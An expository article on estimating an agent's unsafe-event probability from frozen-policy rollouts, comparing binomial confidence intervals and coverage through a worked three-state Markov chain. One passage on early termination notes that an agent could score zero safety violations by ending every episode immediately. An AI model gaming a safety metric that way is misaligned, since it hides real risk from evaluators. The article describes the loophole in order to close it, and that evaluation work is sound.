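# Estimating the Probability of an Unsafe Event from Independent Episodes of a Frozen Policy

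## What is being estimated, and from what

One way to measure how safely an automated agent behaves is to estimate the probability of an unsafe event. An evaluator decides what counts as unsafe, freezes the agent's policy, runs it many times from fresh starts, and counts the runs in which the unsafe event happens within a set number of steps. The estimate is that count divided by the total number of runs. An interval around the estimate, usually at the 95% level, shows how far chance alone could have moved it from the true value. The arithmetic is the same whether the agent is a robot arm, a program that operates a desktop computer, or a language model that calls software tools.

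The method needs no access to the agent's internals. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a buyer, such as a telecom operator, whose vendor delivers a control policy as a sealed program or a remote service. The buyer can only send observations and receive actions, so it cannot use proof methods that examine a network's weights, but it can still count failures. The quantity this count estimates depends on a few definitions, and if one of them is loose, even a correctly computed interval estimates the wrong quantity.

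### Policy, episode and first unsafe step

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed in the episode. An episode, or rollout, is one run of the policy from a freshly drawn starting state until it reaches the horizon H or ends earlier. The horizon is the number of steps within which an unsafe event counts, and the evaluator declares it before seeing any results.

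Once the policy is fixed, the agent's choices and the environment together form a single random process. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, show this for a policy that depends only on the current state. To get the probability of moving from state s to state s′, they multiply the probability that the policy picks each action in s by the probability that the action leads to s′, then sum over all actions. The result is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, multiply the probability of the starting state by the probabilities of all the moves that follow, which gives the probability of each possible episode. An evaluator seldom knows any of these probabilities, but because they exist, the probability of an unsafe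 episode exists too.

The unsafe set is a collection of states or histories that the evaluator lists in advance. Histories are included because some failures can't be detected from any single state. Prashant and Easwaran give the example of a vehicle whose average speed over a stretch exceeds a limit. Goodall and Belardinelli use a rule from the video game Seaquest that a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. They add a 31-state automaton to the game to track the rule, so that the combined state records whether the submarine has broken it. Breaking the rule then means entering a set of combined states, so the same theory covers failures defined by states and by histories.

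Let T be the first unsafe step, the smallest t at which the episode is in the unsafe set, with T infinite if that never happens. The quantity to estimate is then

p(H) = P(T ≤ H),

the probability that an episode of the policy has an unsafe event at or before step H. An episode counts once, whether the unsafe condition lasts for one step or fifty, and p(H) can only rise or stay level as H grows.

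T can be zero. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions, 17 of 22,500 episodes violated a safety clause at step 0, before the robot had done anything. An evaluator can count such scenes or remove them, as Prashant and Easwaran do, but removing them changes the distribution of starting states. These episodes are about 0.08% of the total, so the choice barely affects an estimated risk near 20% but greatly affects one near 0.1%.

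Episodes that end early also need a rule. GS and colleagues point out that an agent can record zero safety violations by ending every episode immediately. They therefore count an episode as failed if it misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. This prevents an agent from scoring well by quitting, but the resulting probability includes missed goals as well as unsafe events.

### A three-state chain with known risk

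A process with three states (normal, degraded and unsafe) illustrates p(H). Every episode starts in normal. At each step, the process moves from normal to degraded with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays in normal. From degraded, at each step, it returns to normal with probability 0.20, becomes unsafe with probability 0.05 and stays degraded with probability 0.75.

Only the first entry counts, so we can treat unsafe as a state that the process never leaves. *Finding Safe Zones of policies Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses the same method, redirecting every exit from a chosen set of states into a sink. The probability of being in the sink at step H is then the probability of having entered it by step H.

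Write a(h) for the probability of becoming unsafe within the next h steps from normal, and b(h) for the same probability from degraded. With no steps left both are zero. With h steps left, the next step goes one of a few ways and leaves h − 1:

a(h) = 0.99 a(h−1) + 0.01 b(h−1)

b(h) = 0.20 a(h−1) + 0.75 b(h−1) + 0.05

One step gives a(1) = 0 and b(1) = 0.05. Two steps give a(2) = 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 and b(2) = 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.0875. Three steps give a(3) = 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.0875 = 0.00137. Repeating the two lines up to the horizon H gives the exact risk, p(H) = a(H). *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) uses the same kind of backward recursion to compute the complement, the probability that a given policy stays inside the safe set for N steps.

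| Horizon H | Exact risk from normal, p(H) | Exact risk from degraded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22% | 19.38% |
| 50 | 8.56% | 26.27% |
| 100 | 17.01% | 33.09% |
| 200 | 31.64% | 44.88% |

The risk is fourteen times as large at 100 steps as at 10, so it is not proportional to the horizon. The process has to degrade before it can fail, and few episodes do both within ten steps. Later the growth slows, because about 0.19% of the surviving episodes become unsafe at each step and fewer and fewer survive. Dividing the 100-step risk by ten would give a 10-step risk of 1.7%, but the true value is 1.2%.

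### What p(H) belongs to

The 17.0% figure applies to a particular combination of policy, distribution of starting states, environment and horizon. Changing any of these changes the quantity being estimated.

The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of the starting state. At ten steps, an episode that begins degraded is about sixteen times as risky as one that begins normal. If 5% of episodes began degraded, the 10-step risk would be 2.1% instead of 1.2%, even with the same machine and the same policy. If the process returned from degraded to normal with probability 0.40 instead of 0.20, and the probability of staying degraded fell by the same amount, the 100-step risk would fall from 17.0% to 10.1%. That improvement could come from a policy that repairs faults sooner or from an environment in which faults are easier to repair, and we cannot tell which from the count of unsafe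 episodes.

A robot policy's success rate also depends on the scenes it is tested in. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines the target as a policy's average outcome over a stated distribution of environments, which covers objects, lighting, table textures and the positions of things. As *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes, an evaluator who repeats a single initial condition has chosen a distribution with all its weight on one point. This is a legitimate way to see whether one policy fails more consistently than another in that setting, but a hundred runs from one start measure the risk from that start only. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) ran fourteen robot policies on the same 8,000 pairs of cases, each pair a base scene and a version that changes during the run, and reports how much each policy's success rate differs between the two.

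The horizon also belongs on the list because declaring H settles how long each sampled episode should be. Researchers in formal verification distinguish bounded reachability, the probability of entering a set within k steps, from unbounded reachability, which has no step limit; *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines both. In the three-state chain the unbounded risk is 100%, since every episode eventually becomes unsafe, after 520 steps on average. Unbounded risk is hard to estimate by sampling because an episode that has been safe so far may still fail later. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) identifies the major difficulty as deciding how long each sampled path should be.

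Deployment is another environment with its own distribution of starting states. Prashant and Easwaran assume that the trajectories they sample in training represent those in deployment. They call this assumption trivial, but no interval computed from test episodes accounts for the possibility that it is false.

### What "frozen" requires

A frozen policy starts every episode with the same weights, prompts, tools, sampling settings and memory. It may still learn within an episode. For example, a robot can build a map of the room and a language model can take notes on its failed attempts, provided that the map and notes are gone before the next episode begins. This learning is part of the rule that turns observations into actions, so it is part of the policy under test.

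The list includes sampling settings because an agent that samples its actions and one that always takes its most probable action are different policies, with different values of p(H). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends freezing the policy and switching exploration off unless the evaluator means to test random behaviour, and its sample code takes the deterministic action at every step. That code would measure the wrong policy for an agent that will sample its actions in use.

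The environment must also be reset. GS and colleagues reset their simulator before each episode, independently draw a new starting state, and draw new sensor and actuator noise, so that no hidden condition carries over. They also define the policy as a function from the observed state to an action, which assumes it has no memory. A remote service that stored earlier queries, or that the vendor updated during the test, would violate this assumption even if the simulator were reset.

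*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), by contrast, describes a benchmark in which industrial robots work through a series of jobs without a reset, and each job depends on the state that earlier jobs left behind. Treating the jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty, so the paper says that the statistics must either treat the whole run as the unit or account for the dependence within it.

### Why the count is binomial

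Score each episode 1 if T ≤ H and 0 otherwise. The episodes are IID, independent and identically distributed, if each has the same distribution and none carries information about another's outcome once that distribution is known. Every score is then 1 with the same probability p = p(H). Any particular sequence of n episodes with k unsafe ones has probability p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), whatever the order. There are C(n, k) such sequences, the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the number K of unsafe episodes follows the binomial distribution:

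P(K = k) = C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k).

The number of unsafe episodes has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). For 100 episodes of the three-state chain at H = 100, the mean is 17.0 and the standard deviation is 3.8, so batches with 11 or 23 unsafe episodes would both be unremarkable.

The argument does not require the steps within an episode to be independent. In the chain they are dependent, since a process that is degraded now will probably be degraded at the next step. Each episode contributes one yes-or-no observation, so a hundred episodes of a hundred steps give a hundred observations, not ten thousand.

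Episodes can be identically distributed even when some starts are far more dangerous than others. If each episode independently has a 5% chance of starting degraded, every episode draws from the same mixture, and the number of unsafe episodes is still binomial. If the evaluator instead fixes the number of degraded starts at exactly five in a hundred, which statisticians call stratification, the number of unsafe episodes varies a little less than the binomial formula predicts.

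*The Critical Horizon* (2026) lists three more ways independence fails: rollouts share randomness, the policy adapts to earlier rollouts, or systematic biases send rollouts down similar paths. Systematic biases don't always break independence, because a frozen policy's tendency to repeat the same mistake is part of p(H). Episodes become dependent when several of them share something that would have come out differently in another batch, such as one random seed or one badly placed camera.

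### What 95% confidence promises

Coverage is the probability, over repeated experiments, that the interval contains the true value. Suppose a thousand evaluators each run 100 episodes of the chain to step 100 and compute a 95% interval from the count. Their counts will differ, and so will their intervals, but if the method has the stated coverage, about 950 of the intervals will contain the true value, 17.0%. Because the count is a whole number, coverage cannot be exactly 95% at every value of p. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which GS and colleagues use, never has coverage below the stated level. The Wilson interval is usually narrower, and its coverage is close to the stated level on average.

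Coverage is a property of the method over a long sequence of intervals from valid models, not of any single interval. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) notes that the statistician Jerzy Neyman stressed this point. An evaluator who has computed a 95% interval from 8% to 16% therefore cannot conclude that p(H) has a 95% probability of lying within it, and in the example p(H) lies outside it.

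In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) show how much the two statements can differ. In one example, there are two independent measurements of an unknown mean. The interval is the whole number line if the first measurement is larger, and empty otherwise. This procedure has exactly 50% coverage, yet anyone who sees the interval knows for certain whether it contains the mean. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, finds misreadings of confidence intervals in every population studied, including people with long experience.

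A probability statement about p(H) itself needs a prior, a distribution describing what the evaluator believed before the test. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) uses a uniform prior for robot success rates and, after s successes in n rollouts, reports a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution. For moderate counts, an interval from this distribution nearly coincides with a Wilson interval, so misreading the Wilson interval as a probability statement about p(H) rarely changes a decision. With very few events, the choice of prior starts to matter.

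Both kinds of interval depend on the assumptions behind the binomial count. Greenland and colleagues add the assumption that the evaluator did not use intermediate results to choose which analyses to publish. A team that runs five batches and publishes only the best one has not produced a 95% interval, even if all five batches were IID and every calculation was correct.

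## A process with known risk: building and checking the Wilson interval

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 independent episodes of the three-state chain for 50 steps each, and 86 of them become unsafe. The estimate of p(50) is 8.6%, and the exact value from the recursion is 8.56%. With a real agent, the evaluator would have only the count. The Wilson interval gives the range of values of p(50) that could plausibly have produced that count. Because we know the chain's true risk, we can also compute how often such an interval contains it, which we could not do for a real agent.

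### Testing every candidate value

The Wilson interval contains every value of p that passes the same test against the observed rate. If the true risk were 6%, the observed rate in batches of 1,000 would vary around 6% with standard deviation √(0.06 × 0.94/1000), which is 0.75 percentage points. The observed 8.6% is about 3.5 standard deviations away. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within z = 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so the evaluator rejects 6%. If the true risk were 8%, the standard deviation would be 0.86 points and the observed rate would be only 0.7 standard deviations away, so the evaluator keeps 8% in the interval.

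Its endpoints are the two values of p at which the gap equals exactly z standard deviations. Write p̂ for the observed rate k/n. Squaring the gap covers both directions at once:

(p̂ − p)² = z² p(1 − p)/n.

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in p gives a quadratic equation:

(1 + z²/n) p² − (2p̂ + z²/n) p + p̂² = 0.

For 86 in 1,000, with z² = 3.8415, this is 1.00384 p² − 0.17584 p + 0.007396 = 0. The quadratic formula gives both endpoints:

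p = [ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

The numbers come to (0.08792 ± 0.01748)/1.00384, so the interval runs from 7.02% to 10.50%. It contains the true 8.56%.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, trace this construction to a 1927 paper by E. B. Wilson. Wilson computed the standard deviation from the candidate p instead of the observed rate. The interval is still approximate because it uses a normal curve in place of the binomial distribution.

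### The pull toward one half

The lower endpoint is 1.58 points below the observed rate and the upper endpoint is 1.90 points above it. The interval is lopsided because p(1 − p) is largest at one half. Candidates nearer to one half have larger standard deviations, so they can lie further from the observed rate before the test rejects them.

The midpoint of the interval is (k + z²/2)/(n + z²), which is the unsafe rate after adding 1.92 imaginary unsafe episodes and 1.92 imaginary safe ones to the batch. Agresti and Coull (2001), in *[Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion]: Comment*, describe it as a weighted average of p̂ and 1/2. The weight on 1/2 is z²/(n + z²), which is 0.4% for 1,000 episodes and 16% for 20. The midpoint for 86 in 1,000 is therefore 8.76%, close to the observed 8.6%, while the midpoint for 1 in 20 is 12.3%, more than double the observed 5%. Agresti and Coull also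 show that the square of the half-width averages the variances at p̂ and at 1/2 with the same weights.

The midpoint does not replace the estimate. An evaluator with 86 unsafe episodes in 1,000 should still report 8.6%, with the interval beside it.

### Other intervals from the same counts

The interval in most introductory textbooks is the Wald interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It uses the standard deviation at the observed rate for every candidate rate, so it is always symmetric around p̂. For 1 event in 20 episodes, it extends below zero. When no event occurs, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, even though 20 or 100 clean episodes cannot prove that the risk is zero.

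At 10 steps, the chain's true risk is 1.22%, so about 29% of batches of 100 episodes contain no unsafe episode. For each of those batches, the Wald interval contains only zero and misses the true risk. The Wilson test calculates a separate standard deviation for each candidate risk, so its interval for the same batch runs from zero to 3.7%.

Clopper and Pearson's 1934 interval uses the binomial formula instead of the normal curve. Its lower limit is the p at which 86 or more events would have probability 2.5%, and its upper limit is the p at which 86 or fewer would have that probability. Software usually computes the limits as percentiles of beta distributions, which cover the range from 0 to 1. The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

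The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, which the data update to Beta(k + 1/2, n − k + 1/2), and it leaves 2.5% of that updated distribution in each tail. The updated parameters are halfway between those of the two Beta distributions that give the Clopper-Pearson limits, and Brown and colleagues prove that the Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval. When no event occurs, they set the Jeffreys lower limit to 0, because the interval would otherwise exclude risks very close to zero.

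The Agresti–Coull interval (1998) simplifies the Wilson interval for teaching. It uses the Wald formula, but replaces the observed proportion with the Wilson midpoint and n with n + z². At the 95% level, this is nearly the same as adding two unsafe and two safe episodes to the data and then computing the Wald interval.

| 95% interval | 86 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 6.86% to 10.34% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
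| Wilson | 7.02% to 10.50% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Agresti–Coull | 7.01% to 10.51% | −0.9% to 25.4% |
| Jeffreys | 6.98% to 10.46% | 0.5% to 21.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 6.94% to 10.51% | 0.1% to 24.9% |

With 86 events, the five methods' lower limits agree to within 0.2 percentage points, as do their upper limits, so the choice between them would not affect any sensible decision. With one event, however, the Wilson lower limit is seven times the Clopper–Pearson lower limit, and the upper limits range from 14.6% to 25.4%.

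### How often each interval contains the truth

When the true p is known, we can calculate coverage by computing the interval for each possible count k and adding up the binomial probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain p.

For 1,000 episodes of the chain at 50 steps, the Wilson interval contains the true risk when the count is from 69 to 102. Those counts have a total probability of about 94.6%, which is the interval's coverage. The Clopper–Pearson interval also contains the true risk at 103, so its coverage is about 95.2%. The Wald interval contains it from 70 to 104, and its coverage of about 95.0% matches the nominal level.

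That last figure is partly luck. Brown and colleagues show that Wald coverage jumps up and down as n or p changes slightly. With 100 trials, coverage is 95.2% when p is 0.106 and 91.1% when p is 0.107. With p = 0.5, it is 95.1% for 17 trials but only 91.9% for 40, so more data can reduce coverage.

Their most striking example has a true p of 0.5%, roughly the level of risk that an evaluator of a fairly safe agent would care about. The Wald interval's coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. When exactly one event occurs, the interval's upper limit is 0.5006% at 591 trials but 0.4997% at 592, so it no longer includes the true value. A batch of 592 has a 15.3% chance of containing exactly one event, so coverage falls by that amount.

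All intervals built from a count have jumps of this kind, but the jumps differ in size. For large batches at the nominal 95% level, Brown and colleagues give the lowest coverage that each method can reach once the expected number of events, np, is above a stated value:

| Expected number of events | Lowest Wald coverage | Lowest Wilson coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| 5 or more | 87.0% | 93.6% |
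| 10 or more | 90.5% | 93.8% |

Many textbooks permit the Wald interval when np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5. By these figures, an interval that meets this rule may still miss p 13% of the time. An evaluator also can't check the rule, because it depends on the unknown p. Replacing p with the observed rate doesn't fix the rule, since coverage is an average over all the counts that could have occurred, including those that fail the rule.

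Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials. For larger samples they find the Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull intervals comparable and recommend Agresti–Coull because it is simplest. However, the Agresti–Coull interval always contains the Wilson interval, and it had the greatest expected length of the five methods compared in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002). Agresti and Coull prefer the Wilson interval for practical work and recommend their own for teaching. Software computes either interval instantly, so an evaluator has little reason to use the wider one.

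### Where Wilson coverage falls to 84%

The figures above cover only batches with at least one expected unsafe episode. The Wilson interval has a serious weakness when the expected number is lower, as it is for the chain at a horizon of two steps. The exact risk there is 0.05%, so the expected number of unsafe episodes in a batch of 350 is 0.175, and the probability of seeing none is 0.9995³⁵⁰, or 83.9%.

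If no unsafe event occurs in the 350 episodes, the interval starts at zero and contains the true probability of 0.0500%. If one occurs, the lower limit is 0.0505%, so the interval narrowly misses the true value, and with more events it misses by more. Coverage is therefore only 83.9%, even though the evaluator has applied the 95% formula correctly. With 360 episodes, the lower limit after one event falls to 0.0491%, so the interval also contains the true value in that case, and coverage rises to 98.6%.

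The same dip occurs at every large sample size. For large n and one event, the lower endpoint of the Wilson interval approaches

[1 + z²/2 − z√(1 + z²/4)] / n = 0.1765/n.

If np is just below 0.1765, the interval contains p only when the count is zero. The probability of a zero count is close to e^(−0.1765), or 0.838, which is the figure Brown and colleagues report. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, this dip in coverage occurs at a true risk of about 1 in 5,700.

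In all of these misses, the interval lies entirely above the true risk, so the evaluator overstates the danger. An evaluator who wants to show that an agent is safe relies on the upper limit, which is more reliable. With one event in a large batch, the upper limit is about 5.67/n. A process with 5.67 expected events would produce one event or none only 2.3% of the time, close to the 2.5% that a 95% interval allows on each side. The corresponding probability is higher for small batches, reaching 3.3% for one event in 20 episodes.

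Brown and colleagues repair the lower limit by replacing the normal curve with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events well. For one event, the new lower limit is λ/n, where λ = 0.051 is the expected count at which the chance of seeing no event is 95%. For two events λ is 0.355, and for three it is 0.818. For one event in 20 episodes, the lower limit falls from 0.9% to 0.26%, and the deep dips in coverage disappear. The evaluator must decide at which count to stop using the repair, so it is partly a matter of taste, and Brown and colleagues express mixed feelings about it.

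### Average or guaranteed coverage

Statisticians disagree about whether an interval with such dips should be called a 95% interval. The Wilson interval's coverage is 95% only on average over all values of p from 0 to 1, whereas Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% at every value but gives a longer interval. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval wastefully conservative. They argue that most statistical models only approximate reality, so the coverage computed from them is approximate too, and a 95% interval should aim for coverage close to 95% instead of always above it.

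George Casella, commenting in the same journal issue, called the shortfall in coverage a defect that nobody should accept: "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta agreed and asked how much longer intervals have to be to guarantee coverage. They compared the recommended intervals with two more refined exact methods, one of them the Blyth–Still–Casella interval, which has guaranteed coverage but is less conservative than Clopper–Pearson. For 25 trials, both exact methods gave shorter intervals on average than Wilson when p was below 0.1 or above 0.9, and they were at most 0.025 longer than Jeffreys. Brown and colleagues replied that the extra length could reach 8% to 10% of the interval's length, which they did not consider negligible.

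Brown and colleagues conceded that the binomial model is sometimes almost exactly right. This matters for counting unsafe episodes because, if an evaluator resets the environment and draws each start independently, the argument that everything is approximate anyway is much weaker.

The average is also taken over the wrong values of p for this purpose. A uniform average over 0 to 1 gives risks below 1% only a hundredth of the weight, but an evaluator of a well-built agent expects the risk to be in that range, where coverage can be poor even if the average is good. With dozens of events, the choice between the intervals makes almost no practical difference, as the 86-event column shows, and the Wilson interval is a good default. The Clopper–Pearson interval is safer when there are only a handful of events or when a contract or regulation requires at least 95% coverage.

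### "What Are the Odds?" and the continuity correction

Researchers in statistical model checking especially need the guarantee, because they run random simulations of a system and draw conclusions about it with a stated confidence. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) studies a version in which the program first estimates every transition probability in the model and then computes the property of interest from those estimates. The intervals for the transition probabilities must all contain the true values at once, so the program divides its permitted error among them.

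If the three-state chain were unknown, there would be five transition probabilities to estimate: two out of normal and three out of degraded. To be 95% confident in all five, the program could compute a 99% interval for each. The probability that at least one interval misses its true value is then at most 5 × 1% = 5%. This bound holds only if each interval has an error of at most 1% at its own true value. An interval with good average coverage can still exceed that error at some values, so Meggendorfer and colleagues exclude the plain Wilson, Wald and Agresti–Coull intervals.

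Earlier programs of this kind mostly used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives p̂ ± √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the permitted error. It has guaranteed coverage but ignores the smaller variance of rare events. For 86 in 1,000 at the 95% level, it gives 4.3% to 12.9%, more than twice the width of the Wilson interval. Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend replacing it with the Clopper–Pearson interval or a Wilson interval with a continuity correction. In their experiments, this change combined with methods that use the model's structure reduced the number of samples by up to a factor of a hundred.

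The correction deals with the mismatch between whole-number counts and a smooth curve. On a smooth curve, the count 86 corresponds to the stretch from 85.5 to 86.5. The corrected test therefore subtracts half an event from the gap before comparing it with z standard deviations:

|p̂ − p| − 1/(2n) = z √(p(1 − p)/n).

The lower limit is then the plain Wilson lower limit for 85.5 events, and the upper limit is the plain Wilson upper limit for 86.5. The interval widens slightly, running from 6.97% to 10.55%. For 1 event in 20 episodes, it runs from 0.3% to 26.9%, which is wider than the Clopper–Pearson interval.

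Meggendorfer and colleagues state as a theorem that the corrected interval has the required coverage for every p. The later paper *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024), which all three of them coauthored, contradicts this. It reports that coverage can fall below the stated level, especially at high confidence levels and for p near 0 or 1.

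The calculation used for the 84% dip can be repeated with the correction. At the 95% level, the lower limit from one event in a large batch is then 0.0522/n. When the expected count is just below 0.0522, coverage equals the probability of no event, which is 94.9%, a trivial shortfall. At the 99% level, the lower limit is 0.0329/n and coverage falls to 96.8%, so the error is more than three times the permitted 1%. A program that divides its error among many transitions uses confidence levels of 99% or higher, where the correction is least reliable.

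Casella favoured the correction because it kept coverage at the stated level in numerical studies, but Brown and colleagues found the corrected interval extremely conservative for most values of p, and Agresti and Coull advise against it for the same reason. Clopper–Pearson, which Budde and colleagues now recommend, actually guarantees coverage, while plain Wilson gives a shorter interval to evaluators who don't need that guarantee.

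### Choosing the number of episodes

Before a test, the evaluator can turn the Wilson formula round and ask how many episodes will give an interval of a required width. Suppose the whole interval should be 2ε wide. Ballarini, Forlin and colleagues (2009), in *Efficient Parallel Statistical Model Checking of Biochemical Networks*, give the solution for n:

n ≥ z² [ p̂(1 − p̂) − 2ε² + √( p̂²(1 − p̂)² + 4ε²(p̂ − 0.5)² ) ] / (2ε²).

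The formula depends on the observed rate, which the evaluator does not have yet and must guess. The cautious guess is 0.5, which gives the largest n and simplifies the formula to z²/(4ε²) − z².

| Expected rate | Episodes for a 4-point interval (ε = 0.02) | Episodes for a 2-point interval (ε = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 150 | 454 |
| 5% | 469 | 1,838 |
| 8.6% | 760 | 3,025 |
| 20% | 1,535 | 6,145 |
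| 50% | 2,398 | 9,600 |

Except at very low rates, halving the width takes about four times as many episodes. The number also depends on the method. In the worst case, a 95% Wilson interval 2 percentage points wide needs 9,600 episodes. For the same width and confidence level, Budde and colleagues compute 9,701 for Clopper–Pearson and 18,445 for the bound from Hoeffding's inequality. Guaranteed coverage therefore takes about 1% more episodes than Wilson with Clopper–Pearson, and nearly twice as many with Hoeffding.

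If the guessed rate is too low, the interval will be wider than planned, so the evaluator should use the highest rate that seems plausible. A pilot batch can supply the guess. The final count is still binomial if the evaluator fixes n from the pilot and excludes the pilot episodes from the count. Ballarini and colleagues instead revise n as results come in, which cut the number of runs by up to 88% when p was near 0 or 1. However, a sample size that depends on the results being counted requires different statistical methods.

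For rare events, a fixed width in percentage points can be a poor target. At an expected rate of 1%, the table lists a sample size of only 454 episodes, which gives an interval from about 0.4% to 2.4%. It is about two percentage points wide, but its upper limit is about six times its lower limit. An evaluator who wants to tell a risk of 0.5% from one of 2% needs a much smaller ε.

Often the risk must be shown to be below a set maximum, and then the width of the interval matters less than the distance between the observed rate and that maximum. If the 50-step risk of the chain must be below 10%, a batch with 86 unsafe episodes in 1,000 is not enough, because its upper limit is 10.5%. By the test from the start of the section, the interval excludes 10% when 0.10 − p̂ is greater than 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90/n). At an observed rate of 8.6%, this requires 1,764 episodes. But nearly half of all batches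 of that size would have a higher observed rate by chance and fail to exclude 10%. To have an 80% chance of excluding it when the true risk is 8.56%, the evaluator needs about 3,250 episodes.

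## One batch of 1,000 episodes read at four horizons

An evaluator who records the step at which each episode first becomes unsafe can estimate the risk at several horizons from one batch. Suppose 1,000 episodes of the three-state chain run to step 200. By step 10, 12 of them are unsafe. The count reaches 86 by step 50, 170 by step 100 and 316 by step 200. Each count has its own Wilson interval:

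| Horizon H | Unsafe by H | 95% Wilson interval | Exact risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0.69% to 2.09% | 1.22% |
| 50 | 86 | 7.02% to 10.50% | 8.56% |
| 100 | 170 | 14.80% to 19.45% | 17.01% |
| 200 | 316 | 28.79% to 34.55% | 31.64% |

The Wilson formula uses only the count and the number of episodes, not the horizon. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tests automatically generated robot policies in batches of ten trials, so it uses a single table of eleven intervals, for 0 to 10 successes, for every method, task and metric.

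### Nested events and correlated errors

Of the 1,000 episodes, 12 are unsafe by step 10, 86 by step 50, 170 by step 100 and 316 by step 200. Each count includes the earlier ones, because an episode that has had an unsafe event by one horizon has also had one by every longer horizon. In any batch, then, the estimated risk can only rise or stay level as H grows, just as p(H) does.

Nesting also links the errors. If a batch happens to contain too many early failures, its estimates at later horizons will tend to be too high as well. For horizons h < H, the correlation between the two estimates is

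√( [p(h)/(1 − p(h))] / [p(H)/(1 − p(H))] ),

the square root of the ratio of the odds. In the chain it is 0.67 between steps 100 and 200, but only 0.16 between steps 10 and 200, because few of the episodes that fail by step 200 have already failed by step 10.

Each interval is still valid on its own. Each horizon has 1,000 independent yes-or-no scores, one per episode, so the count at that horizon is binomial.

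Nesting does matter when the evaluator compares horizons. Between steps 101 and 200, 316 − 170 = 146 of the 1,000 episodes become unsafe. This count is also binomial, and the Wilson interval for the proportion is 12.5% to 16.9%. Subtracting the endpoints of the two original intervals would give 9.3% to 19.7%, which is more than twice as wide because the subtraction ignores the errors that the two estimates share.

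### Claims about several horizons at once

Each interval in the table has about a 5% chance of missing its true value. The chance that at least one of the four misses is between about 5% and 20%, depending on how strongly the errors are correlated. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that all four intervals contain their true values needs simultaneous intervals.

The Bonferroni method divides the permitted 5% error equally among the four intervals, as it did for the chain's five unknown transition probabilities, and it works however the four estimates are correlated. Each interval may miss the true value 1.25% of the time, so z rises from 1.96 to about 2.50 and the intervals become about 27% wider. To guarantee coverage, the evaluator would use 98.75% Clopper–Pearson intervals.

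The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers every horizon. For n independent episodes, it bounds the largest gap between the estimated and true risk at any step:

P( max over H of |p̂(H) − p(H)| > ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(ln 40/(2n)), which is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 episodes. The band extends 4.3 points above and below the estimated curve.

| Horizon H | Wilson, joint over these four | Band for all horizons |
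|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59% to 2.41% | 0% to 5.5% |
| 50 | 6.63% to 11.08% | 4.3% to 12.9% |
| 100 | 14.24% to 20.17% | 12.7% to 21.3% |
| 200 | 28.05% to 35.38% | 27.3% to 35.9% |

At step 50 the band coincides with the Hoeffding interval for the same count, because the two formulas give the same width. The band therefore covers all the other horizons as well without being any wider than a Hoeffding interval for one. At step 200 it is only about 1.5 times as wide as the ordinary Wilson interval, but at step 10 its upper limit is more than two and a half times the Wilson limit. Because its width is constant, the band suits the middle of the curve but works poorly for small risks.

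Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, faces the same problem with many classifiers instead of many horizons. The paper studies runtime guardrails, programs that inspect each action an agent proposes and block the dangerous ones. Ray tests 23 language models as judges, each at four target rates for missing a violation, and computes upper limits that hold simultaneously for all 92 combinations. At a target of 20%, one judge missed 13.8% of the violations, but its upper limit was 26.4%, so Ray does not count the target as met.

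### Why the horizon comes before the results

Suppose a contract allows a risk of 0.2% per step, or 2% at 10 steps, 10% at 50, 20% at 100 and 40% at 200. The ordinary Wilson upper limits are above the allowance at steps 10 and 50 and below it at steps 100 and 200. A vendor who sees the counts first could choose step 100 and report that the upper limit, 19.45%, is within the contract. The Bonferroni upper limit at step 100 is 20.17%, which exceeds the 20% allowance.

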